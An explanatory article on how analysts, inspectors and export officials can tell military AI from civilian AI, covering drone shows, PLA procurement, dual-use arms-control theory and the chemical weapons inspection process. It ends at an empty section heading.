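# Detecting military AI development hidden inside civilian demonstrations and products

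## What counts as hidden military AI development

Hidden military AI development is work on AI for weapons, surveillance or command that the people running it pass off as civilian. Such work is hard to find because the technology is often dual-use, meaning that civilians and soldiers can both use it, often in nearly the same form. Examples include a drone that holds its place in a formation, a robot that climbs stairs and a language model that summarises documents. Governments, inspectors and companies therefore have to judge what an activity is for, frequently from the outside and with little more than a video or a contract notice as evidence.

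On the night of 9 November 2026, 3,000 drones formed pictures above a park in Changchun, in north-east China. The show marked the 77th anniversary of the air force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, according to *3,000 drones light up night sky to mark 77th anniversary* (2026) on China Military Online, the military's news site. Eight days earlier, 2,000 drones had put on a similar show over the southern city of Zhuhai, with 15 displays that included the air force's best-known weapons, according to *Drone light show marking 77th founding anniversary of PLA Air Force* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency.

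The Changchun show demonstrates that somebody can put 3,000 small aircraft in the right places over a city park, on schedule. It does not establish whether the air force has a swarm that could find and attack targets. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes among drones that follow preprogrammed flight paths, drones under central control, and drones that share information and coordinate among themselves. A light show needs only the preprogrammed paths. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that the drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics flew a set pattern and did not interact at all. Entertainers have also flown far more drones than the Changchun show used. *How a spectacular aerial show by China-US team brought Chinese drone tech* (Li, 2026) describes a Texas show in which a Chinese and an American company used 10,183 drones to draw a mythical creature and take a Guinness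 record. The pictures over Changchun were based on the air force's anniversary, but that theme tells an observer very little about the drones.

### Four situations that look alike

Military interest in a civilian product could have several explanations, only one of which involves deception.

A disguised programme is military development that its sponsors deliberately present as civilian. For example, a state laboratory might train software to recognise armoured vehicles from the air but register the project as livestock counting. The cameras, the drones and most of the code might be exactly what a farm would buy, but the laboratory would be lying about the project's purpose and customer. This example is hypothetical because the Chinese robot and drone work that outsiders know best illustrates disguise poorly, having come to light largely through material its sponsors published. The shortage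 of proven cases does not rule out disguised programmes. Experts quoted in Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) thought the true extent of China's military AI was unclear despite its public displays.

Much more often, a military buys what it wants. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The notices listed 1,560 winning organisations. CSET examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts and found that nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. Many of these firms advertise dual-use technology on their websites. A foreign supplier might be dismayed to learn where its components ended up, but the PLA bought these civilian products openly and published the awards.

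Latent capability is civilian capability that someone could later turn to military use, whether or not anyone plans to. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes an AI model that scientists use to look for new drugs. In a demonstration, the model suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours, including highly toxic nerve agents. Making a weapon from a list of molecules would take much more work, and the model's capability did not depend on anyone hiding anything.

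Militaries also copy civilian research. An army engineer might read a university group's paper on keeping a camera fixed on a moving cyclist and use the method in a missile, without the group ever hearing of it. Real cases tend to be more complicated. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) traces the most successful four-legged robots of Unitree, a Chinese company, to innovations that the US military had paid for. The Pentagon had made the research public, and the PLA already holds exercises with armed robots of this type, according to El Español's *La china Unitree aprovecha un proyecto militar de EEUU* (2026). All this could happen without the American researchers knowing how their work would be used.

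Confusing these situations leads to the wrong remedy. Of the three, only the laboratory whose livestock did not exist can sensibly be accused of cheating. The firm that sold robots to an army under a published contract and the chemists whose model a stranger might misuse have not lied. Export controls may suit the firm, and safeguards on the software may suit the chemists.

### Capability, programme and intent

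People arguing about a suspicious activity also tend to confuse claims about capability, programmes and intent. A capability is something a machine or an organisation can do. A programme is an organised effort, with people, money and some sort of schedule, to turn capabilities into something a military can use. Intent is what those in charge mean to do with the result, such as field it, threaten somebody with it or keep it in reserve. A capability makes a programme possible but does not show that one exists, and a programme can run for years before anyone decides what to do with its products.

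Evidence of a capability and evidence of a military programme can come from very different sources, as humanoid robots show. The machines that ran, boxed and danced at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 displayed a capability under controlled conditions. Evidence of a programme came from a Reuters review of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other records for *From dance floor to war* (Baptista, 2026). Reuters found that military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and trying to acquire both robots and the technology to train them.

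Intent is harder to establish. In August 2025 researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology modelled an assault in which troops and six "combat robots" cleared an occupied building room by room. The term covered humanoids, robot dogs and unmanned vehicles. The researchers assumed equipment that might be available in five to ten years, and did not specify what weapons the robots would carry or how they would treat civilians. Such a paper is good evidence of what some military researchers think is worth studying, but armies study many things they never field. Reuters found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit.

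Public displays can also overstate military capability. In December 2025 the PLA's Eastern Theater Command released a montage in which humanoids and robot dogs overwhelm Taiwan's defences. It was a clear message about intent but no evidence of capability, because AI had generated the images. Nine months later, Baptista reported that real humanoids still used a lot of energy and were unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

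The biological and chemical weapons treaties include purpose in their definition of a weapon, through a rule called the general purpose criterion. There is no equivalent rule for military AI.

### Military-civil fusion, and everyone else

Much of the debate concerns China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which Beijing encourages the PLA and the state-owned defence conglomerates to work more closely with civilian firms and universities, so that civilian advances speed up military modernisation. A good deal of this work is public, as the PLA's contract notices show. The policy has not displaced the established suppliers. Of the fifteen organisations that won the most AI-related contracts in CSET's data, eleven were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, and CSET could not say whether the policy explained the newer firms' success. The policy reaches so widely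 across the civilian economy that its existence cannot show whether a particular company works for the military.

Other states do the same under other names. The United States unveiled a dual-use strategy in 1995, its defence research agency DARPA looks for civilian technologies to adopt, and most militaries spend research money on adapting civilian products, according to The Ploughshares Monitor. Ukraine has used computer vision, software that interprets images, to search drone footage for Russian troop movements. Baptista reported that the US Army opened a competition in 2025 for "militarized humanoid capabilities", with roles ranging from reconnaissance to offensive missions in cities and up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. Chinese analysts studying American robotics start-ups face the same problem as American analysts studying Unitree.

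### Who has to decide, and what

Intelligence analysts have the most freedom, because they can answer in probabilities and revise their answers later. They tell a government how likely it is that an activity is military, how far along it is and what might follow.

Treaty inspectors have the narrower task of establishing whether a state is keeping a particular promise. They need a written obligation and some right of access. An inspector who is quite sure that a laboratory does military work has no violation to report if the treaty permits that work.

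Export licensing officers decide whether an item may go to a particular buyer. They cannot wait for certainty, because delaying a decision also holds up the sale. They may also have reason to refuse a sale when nobody is hiding anything, since a latent military capability can be a sufficient concern with some buyers. Checking the buyer against a list of known military suppliers is less reliable than it seems. CSET found that the vast majority of the privately owned vendors and research institutions in its data were not under US sanctions, although each had won at least two AI-related contracts from the PLA.

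Companies face a commercial version of the problem when they check their customers. They must decide whether to sell, keep an account open or ask more questions, usually without secret intelligence. They do have their own records of orders and payments and, if they sell an online service, of how the customer uses it. An outside analyst might never see those records.

The same evidence can therefore be enough for one of these people and far too little for another. A single odd purchase might justify a phone call from a supplier, but would not support a public accusation against a state.

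### What the law forbids

No treaty sets a general limit on military AI. The laws of war govern how a force uses any weapon, and the bans on biological and chemical weapons apply whatever software helped to design one. But a state can train a model to pick out tanks, buy robot dogs or install a chatbot in a headquarters, even secretly, without breaking an arms control agreement. "Violation" often has no agreed meaning for such work, so an accuser needs to name the rule. It will usually be something less than a treaty, such as a condition on an export licence or a supplier's terms of use. If the imaginary livestock laboratory lied on a licence application to get its chips, it broke a licensing rule, though developing the targeting software may not have broken any.

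The closest thing to an international rule on military AI is still under negotiation and covers only autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to extend their talks on these weapons for two more years and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. They did not commit to binding rules, so the legal force of any eventual text is undecided.

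Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to launch negotiations on a rulebook but did not succeed. There is procedural reason for pessimism, because the talks belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which takes decisions by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Russia and the United States both want fewer restrictions. Even a strict agreement on autonomous weapons would leave out most of what militaries do with AI, from planning supply routes to sifting intercepted messages.

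### Would it look the same if it were civilian?

Because there is so little law to rely on, an observer has to judge from evidence, mainly by asking whether an observation would look the same if the activity were civilian. If so, it is weak evidence of military activity, however martial it seems. A diagnostic sign is an observation that is much more likely when the activity is military than when it is not.

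*China is making 1000 UAV drone swarms now*, an older article on the website of Air University, a US Air Force institution, discussed a light show by the Chinese company EHang. Drones that could not reach their programmed positions landed by themselves, and the article treated this as close to a boast that the swarm could improvise and decide how to repair itself. But this feature cannot count as a sign of a military product, because any company that flies hundreds of drones at a public event would want a faulty one to land.

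*China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes products offered by Chinese drone firms and research institutes, some more clearly military than others. One was a coating that absorbs radar at very high temperatures, with specifications for different radar bands. Civilian drone users do not typically need to hide from radar. A radio link with a range of 100 kilometres is less clear-cut, since a few enthusiasts might want one, though Hosford thinks that market must be small. Xuzhou Shuotai Technology offered a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for a small quadcopter. Civilian users such as farmers seem unlikely to want this module, and its product description used the word "strike".

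However, Xuzhou Shuotai was not hiding. Hosford thinks it is a small firm seeking PLA contracts, and it described its product in terms a military buyer would recognise. The question about civilian appearance separates military work from civilian work, but showing that someone has disguised the military work requires separate evidence, such as a false product description or a buyer who does not exist.

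The answers also depend on how well the observer knows the civilian market. Someone who has never heard of pipeline inspection may assume a long-range drone is meant for reconnaissance. Mistaking civilian work for weapons work in this way is a false alarm. The opposite error, a missed programme, occurs when an observer accepts a plausible civilian explanation for real weapons work. Without better evidence, an observer who tries harder to avoid one error will usually make more of the other.

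## How easily military AI can be told from civilian AI

Getting better evidence usually requires a closer inspection, which the people being inspected may have good reasons to refuse. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check for hidden weapons may also learn how the factory builds its power systems. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) built a theory of arms control around this problem in *Dual Use Deception*. They point out that nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree, so being dual-use cannot by itself explain why states managed to limit long-range missiles but not anti-satellite weapons.

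### Detection against disclosure

Their explanation depends on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship carries guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, a state needs a great deal of information from its intelligence services or from inspections before it can believe a rival's promise.

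Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more widely it is used, the more an inspection would expose. Vaynman and Volpe judge integration by the range of uses and by the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technology spreads. An inspector looking at one kind of military drone might spot a weakness that other drones share, or see something sensitive nearby. Even a tour of a civilian factory could help an enemy choose bombing targets for a later war, or help a competitor copy the product.

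Putting the two properties together gives four situations:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Permissive zone: states can spot violations from outside, and inspections would expose little | Detection constraint: states need intrusive inspections, but can often tolerate them |
| High integration | Disclosure constraint: inspections would expose a lot, but states can restrict them or do without | Dead zone: states need intrusive inspections and cannot afford what these would expose |

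Vaynman and Volpe's theory concerns how technology affects negotiated limits on weapons, with everything else held equal. They accept that politics and the balance of power also affect the outcome. An intelligence analyst who collects information without the other state's permission faces only half of the problem, low distinguishability, which makes the analyst's job harder whether or not anyone signs a treaty.

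### The test on 24 weapon technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from rifles to cyber weapons. Some changed so much over time that they count more than once, which makes 29 episodes. The researchers then looked at the limits on each that states had agreed to or tried to agree to.

Only two episodes fell in the permissive zone, and long-range rockets show how a technology can move into it. In 1962 American intelligence found that the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. When the two countries discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the United States therefore asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites with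 a lot of equipment around them. In a 1971 estimate, intelligence analysts easily told the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

Nuclear technology is one of six episodes classed under the detection constraint. A civilian programme can look like a weapons programme until quite late, so the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty needed intrusive inspections. States accepted them partly because an inspector in a reactor hall learns very little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage in the nuclear business, but they raised no wider military concerns.

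The disclosure constraint applied to 16 episodes, most of them involving conventional weapons. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship in a shipyard. When states needed inspections, as in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, they restricted where and when inspectors could go.

That leaves five episodes in the dead zone: drones after 2006, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans regarded it as civilian but struggled to find a way to prove that. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify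 a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures from inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Of the five technologies, only biotechnology produced an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no verification system.

By Vaynman and Volpe's count, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none counts against it. This is a strong result, but the same team scored both the technologies and the outcomes, and some cases are less persuasive than others. The data record no agreement on motor vehicles and no serious consideration of one, so it is hard to say that the technology prevented an agreement. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology are harder for the theory to explain. Both have low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration, yet chemical weapons ended up with an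 intrusive inspection regime and biological weapons with none, so something other than those scores must account for the difference.

AI is not among the 24 technologies in the study. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, and their appendix lists semiconductors and high-performance computers among the exclusions. Both would have scored as indistinguishable and highly integrated. The researchers explain that including such technologies would have made their theory look better supported than it was, because states had little reason to limit them in the first place. But they also describe AI as an enabling technology, so their claims about it are a forecast by analogy with weapons.

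Vaynman and Volpe expect the signs of military use to lie deep in the code, where only a very intrusive inspection would find them. They also expect states to refuse such inspections for fear of exposing other forces and products. They suggest that governments try to manage behaviour instead of capability, by watching what AI systems do rather than who has built them. A government that relies on this can respond only after a system has caused harm.

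### One label, three systems

"AI" covers systems too different to be given a single score for how easily military versions can be told from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by four attributes, and a large language model, a classifier that labels objects in satellite images, and a model that picks out targets for a drone differ on every one.

The physical properties of an AI system may not show whether its use is military. A language model is a file of numbers, and the file looks the same whether the model answers customers' complaints or drafts orders in a military headquarters. An image classifier is also a file, but somebody with access could read its list of categories, and a list that included missile launchers would be hard to pass off as crop monitoring. If a targeting model is used with a drone, an observer may be able to see a bomb rack, which shows that the drone is armed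 but not that software chooses the targets. Lamberth and Scharre pointed out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a "smart" weapon can look a lot like a "dumb" one of the same kind.

A technology's development pathway is how it gets made, and the point at which military and civilian pathways diverge matters. With language models they may hardly diverge, because most of the effort goes into general training that would suit any customer, and a military adaptation can come late and cost little. A military classifier needs labelled pictures of military objects, which a crop insurer has no reason to collect. Developers of a targeting model need footage of vehicles under camouflage and in bad light, and eventually a place to test the model with live weapons, which a parcel delivery company would not need.

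Doctrine and deployment, meaning how people use the finished system, are easier to observe for some military uses of AI than for others. Staff officers who summarise reports with a chatbot and analysts who study satellite images work at desks, much like civilian office workers. A drone unit has to train outdoors, possibly with launch vehicles and a support crew, where satellites may photograph it.

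The remaining attribute is how quickly a civilian system can be converted to military use. An officer can start using a public chatbot in minutes, but official adoption is slower. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on 31 August 2026 only after months of security testing. Retraining a classifier might take days if the labelled images exist and much longer if somebody has to gather them. Drone software also loads quickly, but engineers still have to connect it to a weapon and test whether the combination works.

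The language model therefore scores low on nearly everything. The classifier scores low from outside, but anyone allowed inside could find a few distinguishing signs. The targeting model is as hard to identify as the other two while it is on a laboratory computer, but much easier once it reaches a test range. These scores can change. Vaynman and Volpe rate drones as easy to distinguish until 2006, when the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence, and as hard to distinguish after that.

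### Where in an AI system's life to look

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) developed this point about timing for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey, then at OpenAI, described the dilemma as follows. Models that make the civilian economy more productive also strengthen the armed forces, so states will want to use them everywhere and will then struggle to judge one another's intentions. Hickey suggests four places to look for a difference between civilian and military work.

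Of the model's three inputs, Hickey rates algorithms very low for distinguishability, data low and computing power low to medium. Computing power rates highest because training a leading model takes a large installation that draws a lot of electricity and gives off heat, which satellites and other sensors may detect. Those sensors would not show who the model was for. Developers usually give a model broad training first and then fine-tune it on a much smaller, more specific set of examples. An inspector who could read the fine-tuning data would learn more about the developer's aims from it than from the general training data.

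As models improve, it gets harder to tell military AI from civilian AI by its capabilities. Long-term planning, for example, is useful to both generals and companies, so a model's ability to plan well doesn't show which of them it is for. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty, because armed forces mostly test their models in secret, while companies often test civilian models in the open.

Use cases are more promising where hardware is involved. Hickey rates hardware high and software medium. The example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop some missiles and do little else. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. Its narrowness helped show whom it was meant for. A general model that could track one class of missile might also track another, so it would give less reassurance.

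Deployment is the fourth place Hickey looks for differences between military and civilian AI. How distinguishable they are there depends on how specialised the two versions are and how far civilian progress spills over into military progress. Hickey expresses this spillover as the ratio y/x, where x is the percentage rise in civilian capability and y is the resulting percentage rise in military capability. A ratio close to 1 implies low distinguishability.

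Suppose a new model lets an insurer's staff settle 20 percent more claims a day. An intelligence office adopts the same model but processes only 4 percent more intercepted messages, because its computers are old and its rules require someone to check everything twice. The ratio of the office's gain to the insurer's is 4/20, or 0.2. Two years later, the office has new computers and better rules. The next model again raises the insurer's output by 20 percent, but now raises the office's by 18 percent. The ratio has risen to 0.9, although neither model was designed for intelligence work.

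Those numbers are invented, and real ones would be difficult to get because intelligence offices don't usually publish productivity figures. It is also unclear how to compare a percentage of insurance claims with a percentage of intercepts. More fundamentally, the ratio measures how much civilian progress helps an army, not whether an outsider can tell military and civilian systems apart. An army could get the full benefit of a commercial model while running it on a separate network known to be military.

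In July 2024 Hickey reasonably thought the real ratio was low. He thought models were not robust or reliable enough for many military settings, and that armed forces would have to test them and retrain their people before small improvements made much difference. That view is now out of date. By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok were available alongside Gemini in the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Commercial models were also being used for classified work. The Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI workloads off Anthropic, and officials described early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

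*Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical experts placed with US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps, some of them AI bots, during the war with Iran. A prototype for a transport command is very different from a weapon, and adoption does not prove reliability in combat. But the barriers that Hickey described no longer keep commercial models out of military work, and the ratio for office tasks has probably risen.

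Hickey also saw a partial safeguard in American companies making all the leading models and being able to enforce rules against misuse. That safeguard has weakened. Chinese military tenders name DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. Hickey's reasoning implies that the Pentagon's military-tuned models should be easier to distinguish from civilian ones, but only for someone who can see the tuning.

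### Testing the pessimistic argument

The pessimistic argument is that verification will fail because military AI is indistinguishable from civilian AI and because AI is highly integrated.

Military AI is hardest to tell from civilian AI when it is software on a server. Lamberth and Scharre accept that software is hard to inspect, but argue that a treaty does not have to regulate the software. States that feared swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missile, because a rule covering only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. States could also regulate observable behaviour, such as how an uncrewed naval vessel acts near other ships.

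Such rules have drawbacks. A ban on armed small drones would also take away the simple ones, which some armies will want to keep. A software update can quickly change how a vessel behaves. Some military AI also has no outward signs, and Lamberth and Scharre give the example of AI in nuclear command and control. Their reply would mostly help investigators at a late stage of a hidden programme. Investigators could use it to detect an armed drone on a test range, but not the imaginary livestock laboratory while it was still training its software.

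AI is widely integrated in general, but inspectors visit particular places. Inspecting a drone test range might reveal a good deal about drones but little about the rest of the economy. Inspecting a large data centre could expose much more, since the same chips may serve commercial products, scientific research and intelligence analysis. Heavy civilian use does not by itself rule out inspections. The chemical industry reaches into most of the economy, yet governments agreed to inspections under managed access, which sets limits to protect unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this agreement to the small, specialised role of chemical weapons in armed forces, whereas language models already have a wider role.

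The premises are roughly right for general models but less reliable for AI that comes attached to a weapon. Even where both hold, they suggest only that a check thorough enough to find all military AI would reveal more than states would tolerate, which is a narrower conclusion than the pessimists draw. A government might still settle for a weaker check, or for a limit on something easier to observe.

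Lamberth and Scharre do not rule out intrusive inspections, but they note that if only the software separates a permitted system from a banned one, a state can update it after the inspectors leave. Missile inspectors never had this problem. Inspectors could leave behind devices that report any change, or insist on code fixed permanently in the hardware. But an innocent update just before a conflict could set off the devices' alarm and persuade other states that someone was cheating.

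Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an August essay for War on the Rocks, that better technical checks on models and computing could make agreement harder, even if each check can answer one question without revealing much else. Daley imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computing. Monitors receive only narrow records of how the chips were used, but a series of these records could still show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. The other side could also store the records and analyse them again later with better AI.

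A government that fears spying will share less information. Its rival then doubts its compliance more and asks for more access, while the rival's domestic opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the first government's fear of spying. Better analysis worsens this cycle because it makes each record more useful for both verification and espionage.

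Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not on a seismological calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

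How serious the loop is depends on whether monitors can separate the answer they need from everything else they might learn. Daley calls this "filterability", and wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Recent work has reduced how much extra information leaks to monitors in six limited verification tasks, but Daley regards success against a hostile state as conjecture. No existing AI agreement has given anyone a chance to observe the loop, so the argument is a warning about what may happen. The later history of nuclear testing is somewhat encouraging. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out methods that became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which does cover underground tests.

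Daley's imagined deal would also not show what a training run was for. It could alert Washington that a very large run had begun in China, or Beijing that one had begun in Texas. But chips do the same arithmetic for a drug company as for an air force, and the records would not show which was the customer.

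## How the biological and chemical weapons treaties judge purpose

Neither a computer chip nor a drum of toxic chemical shows how it will be used, and a laboratory may have to grow a microbe to make a vaccine against it. Governments still agreed to ban chemical and biological weapons outright, and for chemicals they built an inspection system that has run since 1997.

### Weapons defined by purpose

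Both treaties use the general purpose criterion, a rule that classes an agent or chemical as a weapon according to its intended purpose, judged partly by type and quantity. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical very broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. This definition includes many useful products. The convention treats these chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, and the exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes" (Article II, online text from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons).

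Suppose a government stores a toxic pesticide ingredient and says it is for farmers. Farming is a permitted purpose, but if there is enough to spray every field in the country for 200 years, the quantity does not fit the explanation. Other governments can then object without proving the government's intent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for purposes including industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. It also allows military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity. For example, an army can keep poisonous rocket fuel because it uses the fuel to power rockets.

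The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule. It bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, protection or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

A list of banned substances would have been simpler to enforce, but a state could have avoided it by developing something new. The list would also have banned substances that armies once used as weapons and that factories now use in bulk. Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* (November 2025) that the 1972 definition has lasted well because it names no technologies. A pathogen designed with AI for hostile use falls under it without amendment.

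Bijl and colleagues also see two drawbacks. Intent is hard to prove, and governments can disagree about what the definition covers. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, from an aircraft. Denmark and the Netherlands held that the convention did not cover insects. In 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council that it had evidence of American-backed biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. Other governments rejected the claim and accused Russia of using the convention to spread disinformation.

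### Lists for the inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists some chemicals in schedules. Article II says the schedules identify chemicals for verification, so they help inspectors decide where to look but do not set the limits of the ban. A chemical that is not on any schedule is still a weapon if somebody makes it to poison people. A laboratory may hold a small amount of a chemical from the most restricted schedule to test gas masks.

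The schedules sort chemicals mainly by how much legitimate business depends on them. The descriptions in the table below follow OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The inspection times come from UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies by the British government office that handles the treaty.

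| Category | What it covers | Minimum notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some legitimate uses, which industry does not make in large quantities | 48 hours before they reach the site | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with significant legitimate uses, which industry makes in large quantities | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours |
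| Other chemical production facilities | Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours |

The last category is the most useful for thinking about AI because inspectors visit these plants because of what they could make. Arms control treaties rarely deal directly with such latent capability. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires governments to declare any site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold drops to 30 tonnes for a single plant's output of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

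### A routine inspection

The process starts with companies reporting their activities to their own government each year. The government then sends declarations to the OPCW. Declarations for the "other" facilities are brief. They give the facility's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and a broad range for production, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

The OPCW then chooses which "other" facilities to inspect at random, with weighting to spread inspections fairly around the world and account for each site's characteristics. In any year, a country can receive no more than three inspections plus 5 percent of its declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower, across Schedule 3 sites and "other" facilities combined. A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections. For a country with 1,000, the formula gives 53, so the limit of 20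 applies. The average site there would be inspected at most once every 50 years.

Inspectors visit more sensitive sites more often. In Britain, according to UKNA, they visit Schedule 1 sites every two or three years and Schedule 2 sites every three or four. The country receives about ten inspections a year.

When the OPCW gives notice of an inspection, British officials telephone the company at once. A team of two to four inspectors flies in, or up to six if they plan to take samples. At the airport, the officials check the inspectors' passports, equipment and mandate, which sets out what they have come to verify. Usually they verify that the declaration is accurate, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting listed chemicals to a banned purpose.

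The company begins by briefing the inspectors for up to three hours, because they arrive knowing little about how the plant works. OPCW's *OCPF PIB Guidelines*, a checklist for briefings at "other" facilities, recommends that companies cover the type of industry, the number of employees, the security arrangements, the layout and the quantities produced. It also suggests saying whether each plant makes only one product or can switch between several. These details prove little on their own, but they give inspectors a coherent account to test. For instance, a company whose fertiliser plant had far more guards than neighbouring plants would have to explain why.

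Inspectors then walk around the site, typically asking to see the production plants, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment, disused buildings, first aid rooms, the fire station and the security office. The guide does not explain why they ask to see first aid rooms, but it is probably because a site prepares for the accidents it expects, so inspectors can compare its medical supplies with what it claims to handle. Inspectors may not operate any equipment, though they can watch staff do so.

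Inspectors do much of their checking at a desk. At sites with listed chemicals, they draw up a mass balance, which is a set of accounts for a substance. Suppose a plant started the year with 40 tonnes of a chemical and made another 300. If it turned 250 tonnes into other products, sold 60 and lost 5 as waste, it should have 25 tonnes left. If the warehouse holds only 18, the plant has to explain the missing 7. Inspectors compare production logs with invoices, delivery notes, import records and stock counts, so a cheat would have to falsify several sets of documents consistently, including some that suppliers and customers also hold.

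These checks are weaker at the "other" facilities. Inspectors verify only the previous year's total production, whereas at Schedule 1 and 2 sites they go back three years. The treaty lets them see records at "other" facilities only if they and the inspected state agree that this would help. In practice, according to the OPCW, inspectors generally ask for and see several kinds of records. They use business registrations to confirm who owns the site, batch logs to check whether the production figures are consistent, and a full list of chemicals on the premises to help rule out undeclared ones.

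Inspections only occasionally include sampling, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. Plant staff collect the samples while the inspectors watch, and analysis takes place on site if possible. At "other" facilities, sending a sample to an outside laboratory requires the inspected state's agreement.

A company can ask for managed access at any point during the visit to protect unrelated secrets. Staff may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers or restrict a sensitive room to one or two inspectors. They may also let inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random instead of seeing everything. Random choice is useful because the company reveals only a little but can't predict which part. UKNA warns companies to use these methods sparingly, since routine use will make inspectors suspicious. A company that covers something still has to show by other means that it is complying.

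Within 24 hours of finishing, the team drafts a report and shows it to the company and the government, which can suggest corrections. Officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are taking no documents without permission. A final report usually follows within two weeks.

Small discrepancies, such as an outdated address or the wrong number of plants, are common, and the company normally just corrects them in its next declaration. More serious errors, such as an undeclared plant, stay open until somebody fixes them. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty". Inspectors can record one without finding a weapon, if missing records prevent a mass balance or if they could not see enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. UKNA describes these findings as very rare but prominent, because other governments take them to suggest that the inspected state is breaking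 the treaty.

### What a clean result establishes

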